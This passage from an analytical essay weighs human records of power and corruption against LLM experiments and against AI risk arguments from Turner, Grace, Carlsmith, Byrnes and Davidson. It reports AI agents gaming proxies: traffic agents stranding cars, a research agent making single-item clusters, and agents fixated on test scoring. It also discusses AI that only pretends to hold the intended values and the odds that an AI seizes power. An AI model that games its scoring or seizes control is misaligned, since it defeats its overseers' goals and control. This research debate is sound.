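| Qwen3.5-2B | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 80 | 100 |

The rules clearly made a difference for some models. Claude had no such cases in ten runs under the socialist template but six in ten under the federal one, despite the federal template's formal checks and balances. Excluding Qwen3.5-4B, which failed every time, the averages range from 48 to 69 per cent across sets of rules and from 23 to 93 per cent across models, so the figures do not show that rules matter more than models.

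Vedanta and Kumaraguru's view that rules stop helping at a certain level of capability is also doubtful. Corruption mostly rose with size among the Qwen models, but these are all small, and the far more capable GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had lower rates. Claude's low rates may be partly due to its training, but the study did not test what causes the difference between models.

The study's counting method also inflates the number of failures. A run fails if the judge flags even one segment, and the 28,112 segments average about 156 per run. If the judge flagged one innocent segment in 200, more than half of all honest runs would fail. Auditors in Brazil have the same problem with bigger town budgets. Human raters who checked 200 segments agreed with 82 per cent of the judge's flags, and the judge missed about a quarter of the segments they considered corrupt. The judge is therefore reasonably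 accurate on single segments, but this doesn't show how reliable its verdicts on whole runs are.

### Models that give away half

In the dictator game, which the Swiss students played in several variants, language models look more generous than people. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, asked eight models to split $10, using ten wordings of the question and repeating each ten times. Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28 per cent on average, according to a review of human experiments cited in the paper. Versions of Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, and a small Qwen model was the most inclined to keep money for itself.

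The models' generosity was sometimes easily changed. System prompts, the standing instructions that companies put before a conversation, affected how much the models gave, and the long one written for DeepSeek's chatbot made several other models give more. Gemini gave away much more when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", which is the same currency. It also became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous.

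Changing the sum doesn't change the dictator's power, which is already complete at $10, so the study can't show the effects of growing power. The models also had no use for the money, so they lost nothing by giving it away. The question "how would you divide this?" is an obvious test of fairness, and equal division is an obvious answer. In The Hierarchical Game, the instruction was to maximize earnings, and Qwen kept everything unless other agents or a manager influenced it. The two studies used different versions of Qwen, so the different instructions may not fully explain the different results.

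### What a role written in a prompt can show

Assigning roles by prompt removes a problem that affects nearly all the human evidence, the chance that people who seek power already differ from those who don't. Borah's king and peasants are copies of one model, so the king's behaviour can't come from having the kind of character that seeks power. The researcher can also rerun the same situation under a different rule, which is impossible with a real country such as Uganda.

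However, the models learned from human writing, which is full of greedy kings and corrupt ministers, so a model given the role of king may do what a king in a story would do. Borah tested this by replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral names for two models. GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool almost at once, and GPT-4o still preserved it. Vedanta and Kumaraguru likewise removed the political labels from GPT-5-mini's prompts and found a broadly similar pattern. These checks make it unlikely that the labels alone produced the results, but they cover only three models. The neutral prompts also still described someone who moves last and may take everything, a situation that a model could recognise from its training text.

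Short descriptions of status can affect what models write. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had six models play pairs such as a principal and a teacher. Senior characters succeeded in persuading junior ones 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often than the reverse. Responders were also 2 to 4 points more likely to comply with a harmful request when it came from a senior character. In GPT-4.1's conversations, senior characters said "we" more and "I" less, as psychologists have found human leaders do. These effects are small, but they are in the same direction as in people, as one would expect of systems that learned from human conversations.

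Only Borah's study gives one agent progressively more power over the others, and even there the most a leader can take in a round grows from $30 to at most $120. The Hierarchical Game adds a manager but does not gradually increase its power, and the simulated governments distribute authority in different ways. No study had a model state a limit and then followed the same agent as its power grew well past that limit, so none meets the checklist used for Carnegie and Museveni. The tests do show that a model's conduct can change sharply when its role changes, without further training. None used the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates they report may already be out of date.

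### When capability grows

Experiments on capability don't need to assign the model a role. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second system that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. This prediction is a proxy for people's actual opinion. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a language model is optimised heavily for this proxy. Human ratings for every answer would have been expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller ones.

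The proxy score kept rising, while the score from the stand-in judge rose at first and then fell. One of their methods was simply to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method they found that the judge's score follows

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the model's answers from where they started, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 1/200, this is exactly the invented curve for money in the first section, x − x²/200. The other method, reinforcement learning, gave a slightly different curve that also turned down. Larger reward models, trained on more ratings, held up better. A more accurate proxy therefore tolerates more optimisation before it fails.

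In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt instead varied the agent's capability, for example by enlarging its neural network or training it for longer. They gave agents slightly wrong goals in four simulated settings, including traffic control and diabetes treatment. More capable agents often scored higher on the wrong goal and lower on the right one, and in some cases the change was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge cars smoothly onto a motorway. Networks above a certain size learned to hold cars back on the slip road, so that the many cars already on the motorway kept moving fast while a few waited indefinitely.

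These experiments are much closer to the proxy-pursuer in the first section than anything in the human record, because the researchers knew the true goal and could change capability while keeping everything else the same. The agents were also built to maximise a single number, which shard theory says people don't do.

Recent work reports similar trouble with language models that carry out research by themselves. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes one that had to sort items into nested groups and was scored on how alike the items in each group were. The agent raised its score by creating more and smaller groups, until many contained a single item. Such groups score perfectly but are useless. The developers limited the number of levels and added another measure, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three of their standards for a usable result. They concluded that the standards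 themselves conflicted, so a better agent might not have helped. The agent kept working on the target, whereas a person would probably have complained about it.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that a July incident involving OpenAI agents seemed to stem mainly from the agents' interest in how a test was scored.

Theorists have tried to establish when such failures should become serious. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising the expected value of a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. A less capable agent can use the same imperfect proxy to do better than people do now. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law, because the agent needs enough capability to be useful but not so much that it finds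 the proxy's flaws. The proof does not cover a system that pursues its goal only loosely, and whether trained language models are strict maximisers is an open question.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that training doesn't reliably produce a system that pursues even the proxy. The developer's aim differs from the objective written into training, and so does the trained model's behaviour. The paper argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point more optimisation will make results worse, so regulators or developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose systems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did find that point, but they had a judge that could score every answer, and they found it by going past it. A system with real authority usually has no such judge, and going past the point may cause the harm that everyone wanted to avoid. The argument for a limit is strongest where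 mistakes are irreversible and weaker for a task like sorting items into groups, where developers can look at the result and start again.

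## What the human record implies for AI

In the training experiments, agents with imperfect goals often did worse by their designers' standards as they became more capable. People have imperfect goals too, but most of us would not expect a close relative to destroy everything of value if he became very clever and powerful. Alex Turner, one of the researchers who developed shard theory, built an argument on that intuition in August 2022.

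### Turner's brother

Turner was arguing against the view that a sufficiently powerful AI with slightly wrong values will wipe out nearly everything people care about. His argument has three premises:

1. His brother cares about him, but in an ordinary and imperfect human way.
2. If his brother became a superintelligent dictator, the future would still contain a lot that Turner values.
3. If enough power always turned imperfect caring into disaster, his brother's rule would be a disaster by Turner's standards.

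So power does not always have this effect. A defender of the view could reply that the brother cares perfectly in whatever way matters. But families produce that kind of caring without any special technique, so perfect caring would be common, and giving it to an AI might be easier than the view suggests. The only other reply is that the brother's rule really would be worthless to Turner. Turner does not find that believable, though he accepts that a dictator-brother could be quite bad for other reasons.

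Turner uses a raffle to explain why anyone would expect disaster. The winner may choose one prize. One is a book worth 10, which he judges with a typical error of 1. The others are widgets worth 1 each, which he judges with a typical error of 4. If the book looks as if it is worth exactly 10, each widget has about a 1.2 per cent chance of looking better. The chance that at least one widget looks better is 12 per cent with ten widgets and 71 per cent with a hundred, and with a thousand it is almost certain. A winner who considers more prizes is more likely to choose a widget, even though his judgements are right on average. An AI that rates a trillion plans and carries out the one with the highest rating could make the same mistake on a far larger scale.

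Turner accepts this arithmetic but says he would never choose plans that way, because he can already see that the procedure is bad. The rest of his argument is a dialogue with an imagined Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and did most to popularise the pessimistic view. The imagined Yudkowsky says that people care about their relatives because natural selection favoured it. Turner replies that this explains how the caring arose but not why it works. Someone who asks why a car is so fast learns little from hearing that it has just been to the garage. Evolution made people care about their relatives rather than want as many descendants as possible, and they still care about them in a world very different from the one in which that caring evolved.

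Turner published the dialogue with a warning that he now considered its presentation "somewhat confused" and better understood where the problems arise in the standard account of alignment. He released it anyway because he thought something was better than nothing. The warning does not retract his conclusion, which is modest. One example of a kind brother is enough to refute the claim that imperfect values always end in disaster, but the example doesn't show how often they do.

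### Whether people can predict what power would do to them

The second premise rests on introspection. In another version of the story, Turner himself grows steadily more intelligent over a very long life. He says he knows he would not harm his brother because, when he imagines facing the choice, he finds that he would not want to become someone who would.

Carnegie also tried to imagine his future self, and he was wrong about when he would stop making money and how continuing would affect him. Museveni condemned leaders who stay in power too long, then did the same himself. Of the Swiss students whose power grew and who had called the selfish payment irresponsible, four in five later chose it at least once.

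Yudkowsky suggests that introspection might fail here because natural selection favoured people who sincerely believed that the old chief was corrupt and the tribe needed a new one, and who enjoyed the privileges of power once they had it. On this account, the young revolutionary has no plan to abuse power, but he has dispositions that he has never had reason to notice. If Yudkowsky is right, a person who looks inward and finds only good intentions has learned little about how he would behave as a ruler. The theory is speculative, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be egalitarian, so few of our ancestors can have ruled others the way a modern president does.

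However, Carnegie and Museveni misjudged their appetite for money and office, while Turner is predicting whether he would keep loving his brother. Predictions about close attachments may well be more reliable. Museveni's son and wife both hold high office, so power doesn't seem to have made him neglect his family. But a brother is a favourable example, because a dictator can be generous to his relatives while he jails his opponents. Most of the people affected by a powerful AI would be in the position of ordinary Ugandans. For Turner's argument to reassure them, the AI would have to care about strangers roughly as much as a decent man cares about his brother.

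Turner's claim also covers only what he can foresee. He says he would refuse any change to himself that he could see would end his concern for his brother. Carnegie probably never faced a choice like that. Between 1870 and 1889, he only had to stay in business one more year at a time. A more intelligent person might notice this kind of gradual change earlier, but might also be better at finding reasons for it.

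### How close is close enough

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes an argument similar to Turner's, but one that does not depend on anyone's self-knowledge. People probably disagree about values even after long reflection. If so, human values span a region rather than a single point, and a future shaped by an AI with values inside that region would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other person. Grace grants that this could still be a huge loss to you if your ideal future is vastly better than anyone else's, but in that case other people's values would be a problem for you as well as the AI's.

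Grace describes a second, larger region of agents whose values are worse but who behave acceptably because it is in their interest. For this reason, most particularly evil people do nothing too objectionable. She expects this region to be smaller for agents more capable than we are, and the human record supports her. In Brazil, first-term mayors stole less than mayors who could not run again. The difference came from having to face another election, which a sufficiently powerful agent could ignore.

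The question then is how large a difference in values people could tolerate, and whether training can get an AI that close. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, in that leaving out one component can ruin everything. An AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might repeat a single excellent experience for ever. Grace replies that a human face also looks wrong without a nose, but image generators trained on photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, and a philosopher listing human values from memory might leave out a value. A system that learns from many examples tends instead to make small errors throughout.

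I find the comparison with faces helpful but incomplete, since a picture of a face does nothing after it is finished, while an AI acts on its values, and its actions take it into situations unlike any of its training examples. Grace also concedes that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values. Such a system's real values could be almost anything, and its good behaviour would be as uninformative as a campaign promise. Jenner (2022) replied to Grace that existing work answers her objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoids them. If such a version does avoid them, the case for worrying about AI doesn't need the claim that every small error is fatal.

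### Whether people are safe only because they are weak

Turner's critics can accept that his brother is harmless and say this is because no human can search for plans very effectively. In the first section's table, the agent pursuing money behaved well until it could reach more than 100. If every human is below that point, decent human behaviour is very little evidence of how a more capable agent with imperfect values would behave.

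In an online discussion between two AI safety researchers, the more optimistic one said that his friends were as confused about human values as everyone else, yet superintelligent AI systems resembling them sounded broadly fine. The other replied that friends seem trustworthy only because they lack optimisation power. The optimist then asked whether the world would be better or worse if a friend became ten times more intelligent, or could stop time for everyone but himself and a laptop.

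The sceptic thought a much more effective person would do more harm, because ordinary people bumble and their good and bad moves mostly cancel out, while the more effective person's mistakes would not be cancelled. As evidence, the sceptic said that well-intentioned dictators often do great harm, citing Stalin's collectivisation of farms, the closing of Japan under the shogun Tokugawa Iemitsu, and Hugo Chávez's nationalisation of industries in Venezuela. The optimist had already said that he would doubt either the good intentions of such men or their freedom to act, since a dictator may have to spend most of his power on keeping it. He also asked whether the sceptic would make a friend ten times less intelligent, because it would be a strange coincidence if people were already at the safest level. The sceptic accepted that humanity would be safer from itself if it were less clever, just as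 chimpanzees are in no danger of driving themselves extinct.

The dictators are weaker evidence than the sceptic suggests. Stalin gained the authority to reorganise every farm in the country, but he did not come to understand farming any better. A superintelligent friend would gain both authority and understanding, and would presumably foresee a famine. The sceptic acknowledged this difference but doubted that foresight would grow as fast as power. There is almost no historical evidence to settle the question, because Museveni gained authority, and Carnegie and the lottery winners gained money, but nobody has ever become ten times more intelligent. Turner admits a related difficulty in a footnote, that people may find it hard to increase their intelligence without losing their values.

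Dependence on other people also limits what even dictators can do. A ruler needs soldiers, clerks and farmers to carry out his plans, and they have ordinary human values and limited patience. An AI that could do all of that work itself could try things that no tyrant could have got people to do. So the critics are probably right that the human record contains no example of extreme optimisation. But their own claim about extremes then has only theory and small experiments, with agents built to maximise a single number, to support it.

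### Why other people would be spared

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in *An even deeper atheism* why the argument from fragile values should apply to AI systems and not to other people. The argument applies extremal Goodhart to two slightly different sets of values. Optimising hard enough for one set leads to an outcome that is no better than random by the standards of the other. The argument sets no minimum difference between the values and does not require either party to be a machine.

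Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with people living happily in simulations. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of futures that have lost nearly all their value. If these friends still held their views after careful reflection, they would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky's values as the standard imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. The two groups read the same blogs and agree on most everyday questions, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco that share a track for many stops and then end in different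 cities.

Carlsmith says nobody has defended the convenient empirical hypothesis that people would converge on the same values if they all thought hard enough. Pessimists about AI argue that reality corrects an agent's false beliefs but not its values, so an AI reflecting on its goals could end up anywhere. The same argument applies to people. People start with values closer to one another's than to an AI system's, but no one has shown how close they must be to converge.

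Carlsmith argues that the premises of this reasoning, if nothing is added to them, lead toward the conclusion that none of us can trust anyone else with the future. A person couldn't even trust himself next year, since he may read a book or fall in love and come to value slightly different things. Nobody holds that view, including Yudkowsky, and Carlsmith doesn't accept all the premises, which he thinks are open to question on many grounds. He also thinks that a great many people would do far better than the paperclip AI if they had total power. He writes that if extreme optimisation turned out to be fairly harmless between people with different values, this might be a clue about how harmful it would be with various sorts of AI.

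Carlsmith and Turner therefore start from the same inconsistency. Turner concludes that the fragility argument is wrong, because he is sure of his brother. Carlsmith is less interested in who would make a good dictator. He points out that people have never had identical values but have still lived together, largely through checks and balances, incentives and hard limits on what anyone can do. On this view, the danger is any agent, human or AI, becoming an unchecked ruler of everything.

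He also warns against taking too much comfort from this, since AI could upset the existing balance of power. Having many competing AI systems would not help much if none of them cared about people, and he thinks good values need enough power behind them to be protected. One reader objected that the essay seems to rest on a stronger claim, that each additional powerful agent with different values makes everyone else worse off. The reader pointed out that population growth adds such agents all the time, yet most people do not think they would be better off in a world of 800 million people. This example applies well to AI systems that trade and live under the same laws as everyone else, but the reader admits that it fails if the newcomers can combine against everybody else.

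### Evolved drives and the approval of others

The record of rulers and rich people is an imperfect guide to AI because AI differs from them in several important ways. Some of these differences make the record look too pessimistic, and others make it look too reassuring.

One difference is that people seem to enjoy power over others for its own sake. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky described the tendency to be corrupted by power as "a specific biological adaptation" that depends on particular circuits in the brain, and argued that a well-designed AI would not develop it spontaneously. He thought people should follow a rule against seizing power even when doing so seems to serve the common good, because this tendency makes their judgement on the matter untrustworthy. He also thought that a society of AI systems with accurate judgement would not need such a rule.

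If that is right, the human record overstates the danger. A machine would not come to love power for itself, as Mill's man does, and the study in which language models competed to be manager found no sign of such a love. But Yudkowsky was writing about a well-designed AI, long before developers trained systems on text written by humans, who love power. He also did not address instrumental reasons for seeking power. Whatever an AI wants, it may seek power to get it, as Hobbes's kings did, even if it has no evolved taste for ruling. The evolutionary story also doesn't explain all human tyrants. Stalin lived fairly plainly for a man who could have had anything, and he used his power mainly to acquire more and to punish people he regarded as enemies.

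People also have an evolved drive that restrains them, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls "Approval Reward" in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. The brain produces a reward when someone whose opinion matters to us is pleased with us, or when we merely imagine that they would be. As a result, people follow norms when nobody is watching and feel proud of it. Byrnes thinks this reward occurs thousands of times a day. He contrasts people with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever it obeys a rule. The robot would learn to want to be seen obeying, which is a much less trustworthy motive.

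Whether an AI would have this drive depends on how developers build it. Language models imitate people, so they show some of the behaviour that approval produces. Pessimists think this behaviour is superficial and will break down as the models improve. Byrnes does not take a side on that, but he expects the most powerful systems to learn mainly by trial and error, as game-playing programs do. Those systems would lack the drive unless programmers wrote it into the reward, and nobody yet knows how to do that. The human record is too reassuring about such systems, because Turner's brother, Carnegie and even Museveni have all cared what somebody thought of them. Byrnes is himself a pessimist, and his account of the brain is a hypothesis.

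The same drive may also help to explain why people's limits change. According to Byrnes, people mostly want to have desires that would impress their friends and idols, and they don't much mind if those desires change over the years. That would fit the change in the people Carnegie compared himself with. An agent without this drive would have a reason to protect its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve goals it keeps. It would therefore be less likely than Carnegie to abandon an earlier aim, which is good only if the aim was right.

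### Saturation, death and rivals

Most people eventually have all they want for themselves. Buffett thought that spending more than 1 per cent of his fortune on his family would make them no happier, and the lottery winners mostly bought themselves a little more free time. This limit makes people safer to live with, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose an AI is certain to get 1 per cent of the world's resources if it cooperates with people. It could instead try to seize everything, but it would get nothing if it failed.

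Suppose an AI holds 1 per cent of all resources and could try to seize the rest, but would lose everything if it failed. If its satisfaction is proportional to its resources, the attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeds 1 per cent. If its current share already gives it 99 per cent of the satisfaction it could have, the chance must exceed 99 per cent. The human record makes the first sort of AI look safer than it is, but is roughly right about the second. Carlsmith asks whether developers could give an AI values that saturate like the second AI's, if saturation is what makes other people tolerable. No law of nature prevents it, but a system trained to raise a score usually has no point at which the score is high enough. Some human desires, such as the wish to rank above other people, do not saturate either.

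People also lose their power when they die, if not before. Museveni is 81, so whatever he has done to Uganda, someone else will govern it before long. Knowing that their power will end affects how people behave. Andrew Carnegie, for example, believed that a man who died rich died disgraced, so he had a deadline for giving his money away. An AI need not age, and people can copy it, so a mistaken goal could stay in force indefinitely. This is another reason to expect the human record to understate the harm an AI with a mistaken goal could do once in control.

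An AI may have little interest in the distant future. Grace gives the example of a chess player who cares only about winning his current timed game, and so has no reason to spend his minutes accumulating resources that would make him a better player in ten years. People who expect to live for decades and have children often do have reasons to accumulate resources. An AI whose goals ended with each task would be less inclined to gather power than most people are, though companies have a commercial motive to build systems that pursue longer projects.

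Courts, voters, generals and competitors held back many of the presidents who wanted another term. An AI much stronger than everyone around it would meet no such resistance, so the best human evidence about it comes from people who were free of the usual checks, such as mayors in their last term and students dividing money anonymously. An AI about as capable as a person, working among many others, would face much the same restraints as people do, and possibly tighter ones if its owners read everything it writes. But fear of rivals also drives people to seek power, as Hobbes saw, so an AI with nothing to fear might want less of it.

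### Who takes power, and who controls the training

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a world in which one person uses AI to seize total power with a world in which an AI seizes it. He leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad, but he presents this as a rough research note and says he is not very confident in it.

Selection is central to Davidson's comparison, because the person who ends up ruling the world would not be a typical human. He expects someone self-obsessed, with the traits psychologists call the dark triad: narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. Such a ruler might also be vengeful or sadistic, which an AI probably would not be. But an AI that seized power would not be typical either, because its developers would have tried and failed to prevent the seizure.

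AI systems could have better values than humans on average and still be more likely to seize power. Suppose we score everyone's values, with higher scores for better values, and assume that only agents scoring below −2 would seize power. Human scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AI scores average 1, but their standard deviation is 3 because people know much less about AI systems. If both distributions are normal, about 2% of humans and 16% of AI systems would score below −2.

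| | Average score | Spread | Share that would seize power | Average score of those that would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | 2% | −2.4 |
| AI systems | 1 | 3 | 16% | −3.6 |

The typical AI in this example is nicer than the typical person, but the AI that takes over is worse than the person who does. Davidson draws a graph with the same shape but is less worried than it suggests. He argues that whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on its respect for rules and other people's rights, and only partly on how good its long-term aims are. An AI might not learn to defer to people but still learn to want good things for them. If seizing power had nothing to do with an agent's aims, the last column would show the ordinary averages, 0 and 1, and the AI would be the better ruler.

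Studying dictators is a poor way to predict how an AI would behave if people gave it authority, because dictators wanted power and fought for it. A company can put any system it likes in charge of a budget, and the randomised experiments and the lotteries are closer to that case. The evidence from dictators would be more relevant if the system took the authority for itself.

Davidson also suggests that many bad people behave badly for instrumental reasons, and might treat others better once they were secure and had everything they wanted. The careers of rulers give this only weak support. Museveni has had little to fear for years, and his opponents still go to jail. But he has never been as secure as a ruler with an army of obedient machines would be, so the prediction remains untested.

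The last difference, and the one people can do most about, is that developers can shape an AI's character, whereas nobody designed Carnegie's. Natural selection favoured selfishness whenever it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and people still benefit from small selfish acts throughout their lives because parents and neighbours cannot see their thoughts or watch them all the time. Developers choose what an AI learns from and can monitor what it does and, to some extent, what it thinks. Davidson therefore expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than people do, and he described the models of early 2025 as already nicer than most people.

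His caveat has held up better than his optimism. Developers were running out of human text, so he expected future systems to spend most of their later training on automated tasks with automated scoring. That training would reward traits such as making progress minute by minute, doing only what the task strictly requires, and disliking the sight of a clock running down. Each trait is a proxy for useful work, and nobody has much idea what an agent devoted to one of them would do with a government or an economy. The OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident seem to have been preoccupied with how a test was scored, which looks rather like what he was worried about.

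Davidson thinks that even these systems would keep some concern for people and create a good deal of value, although they might waste much of the future. As a remedy, he suggests that a company training an AI to write software could place it in a simulated firm with colleagues and customers, and reward it for treating them well as well as for writing code that works. Carnegie also feared what his work would do to his character, but he could only promise himself that he would stop.
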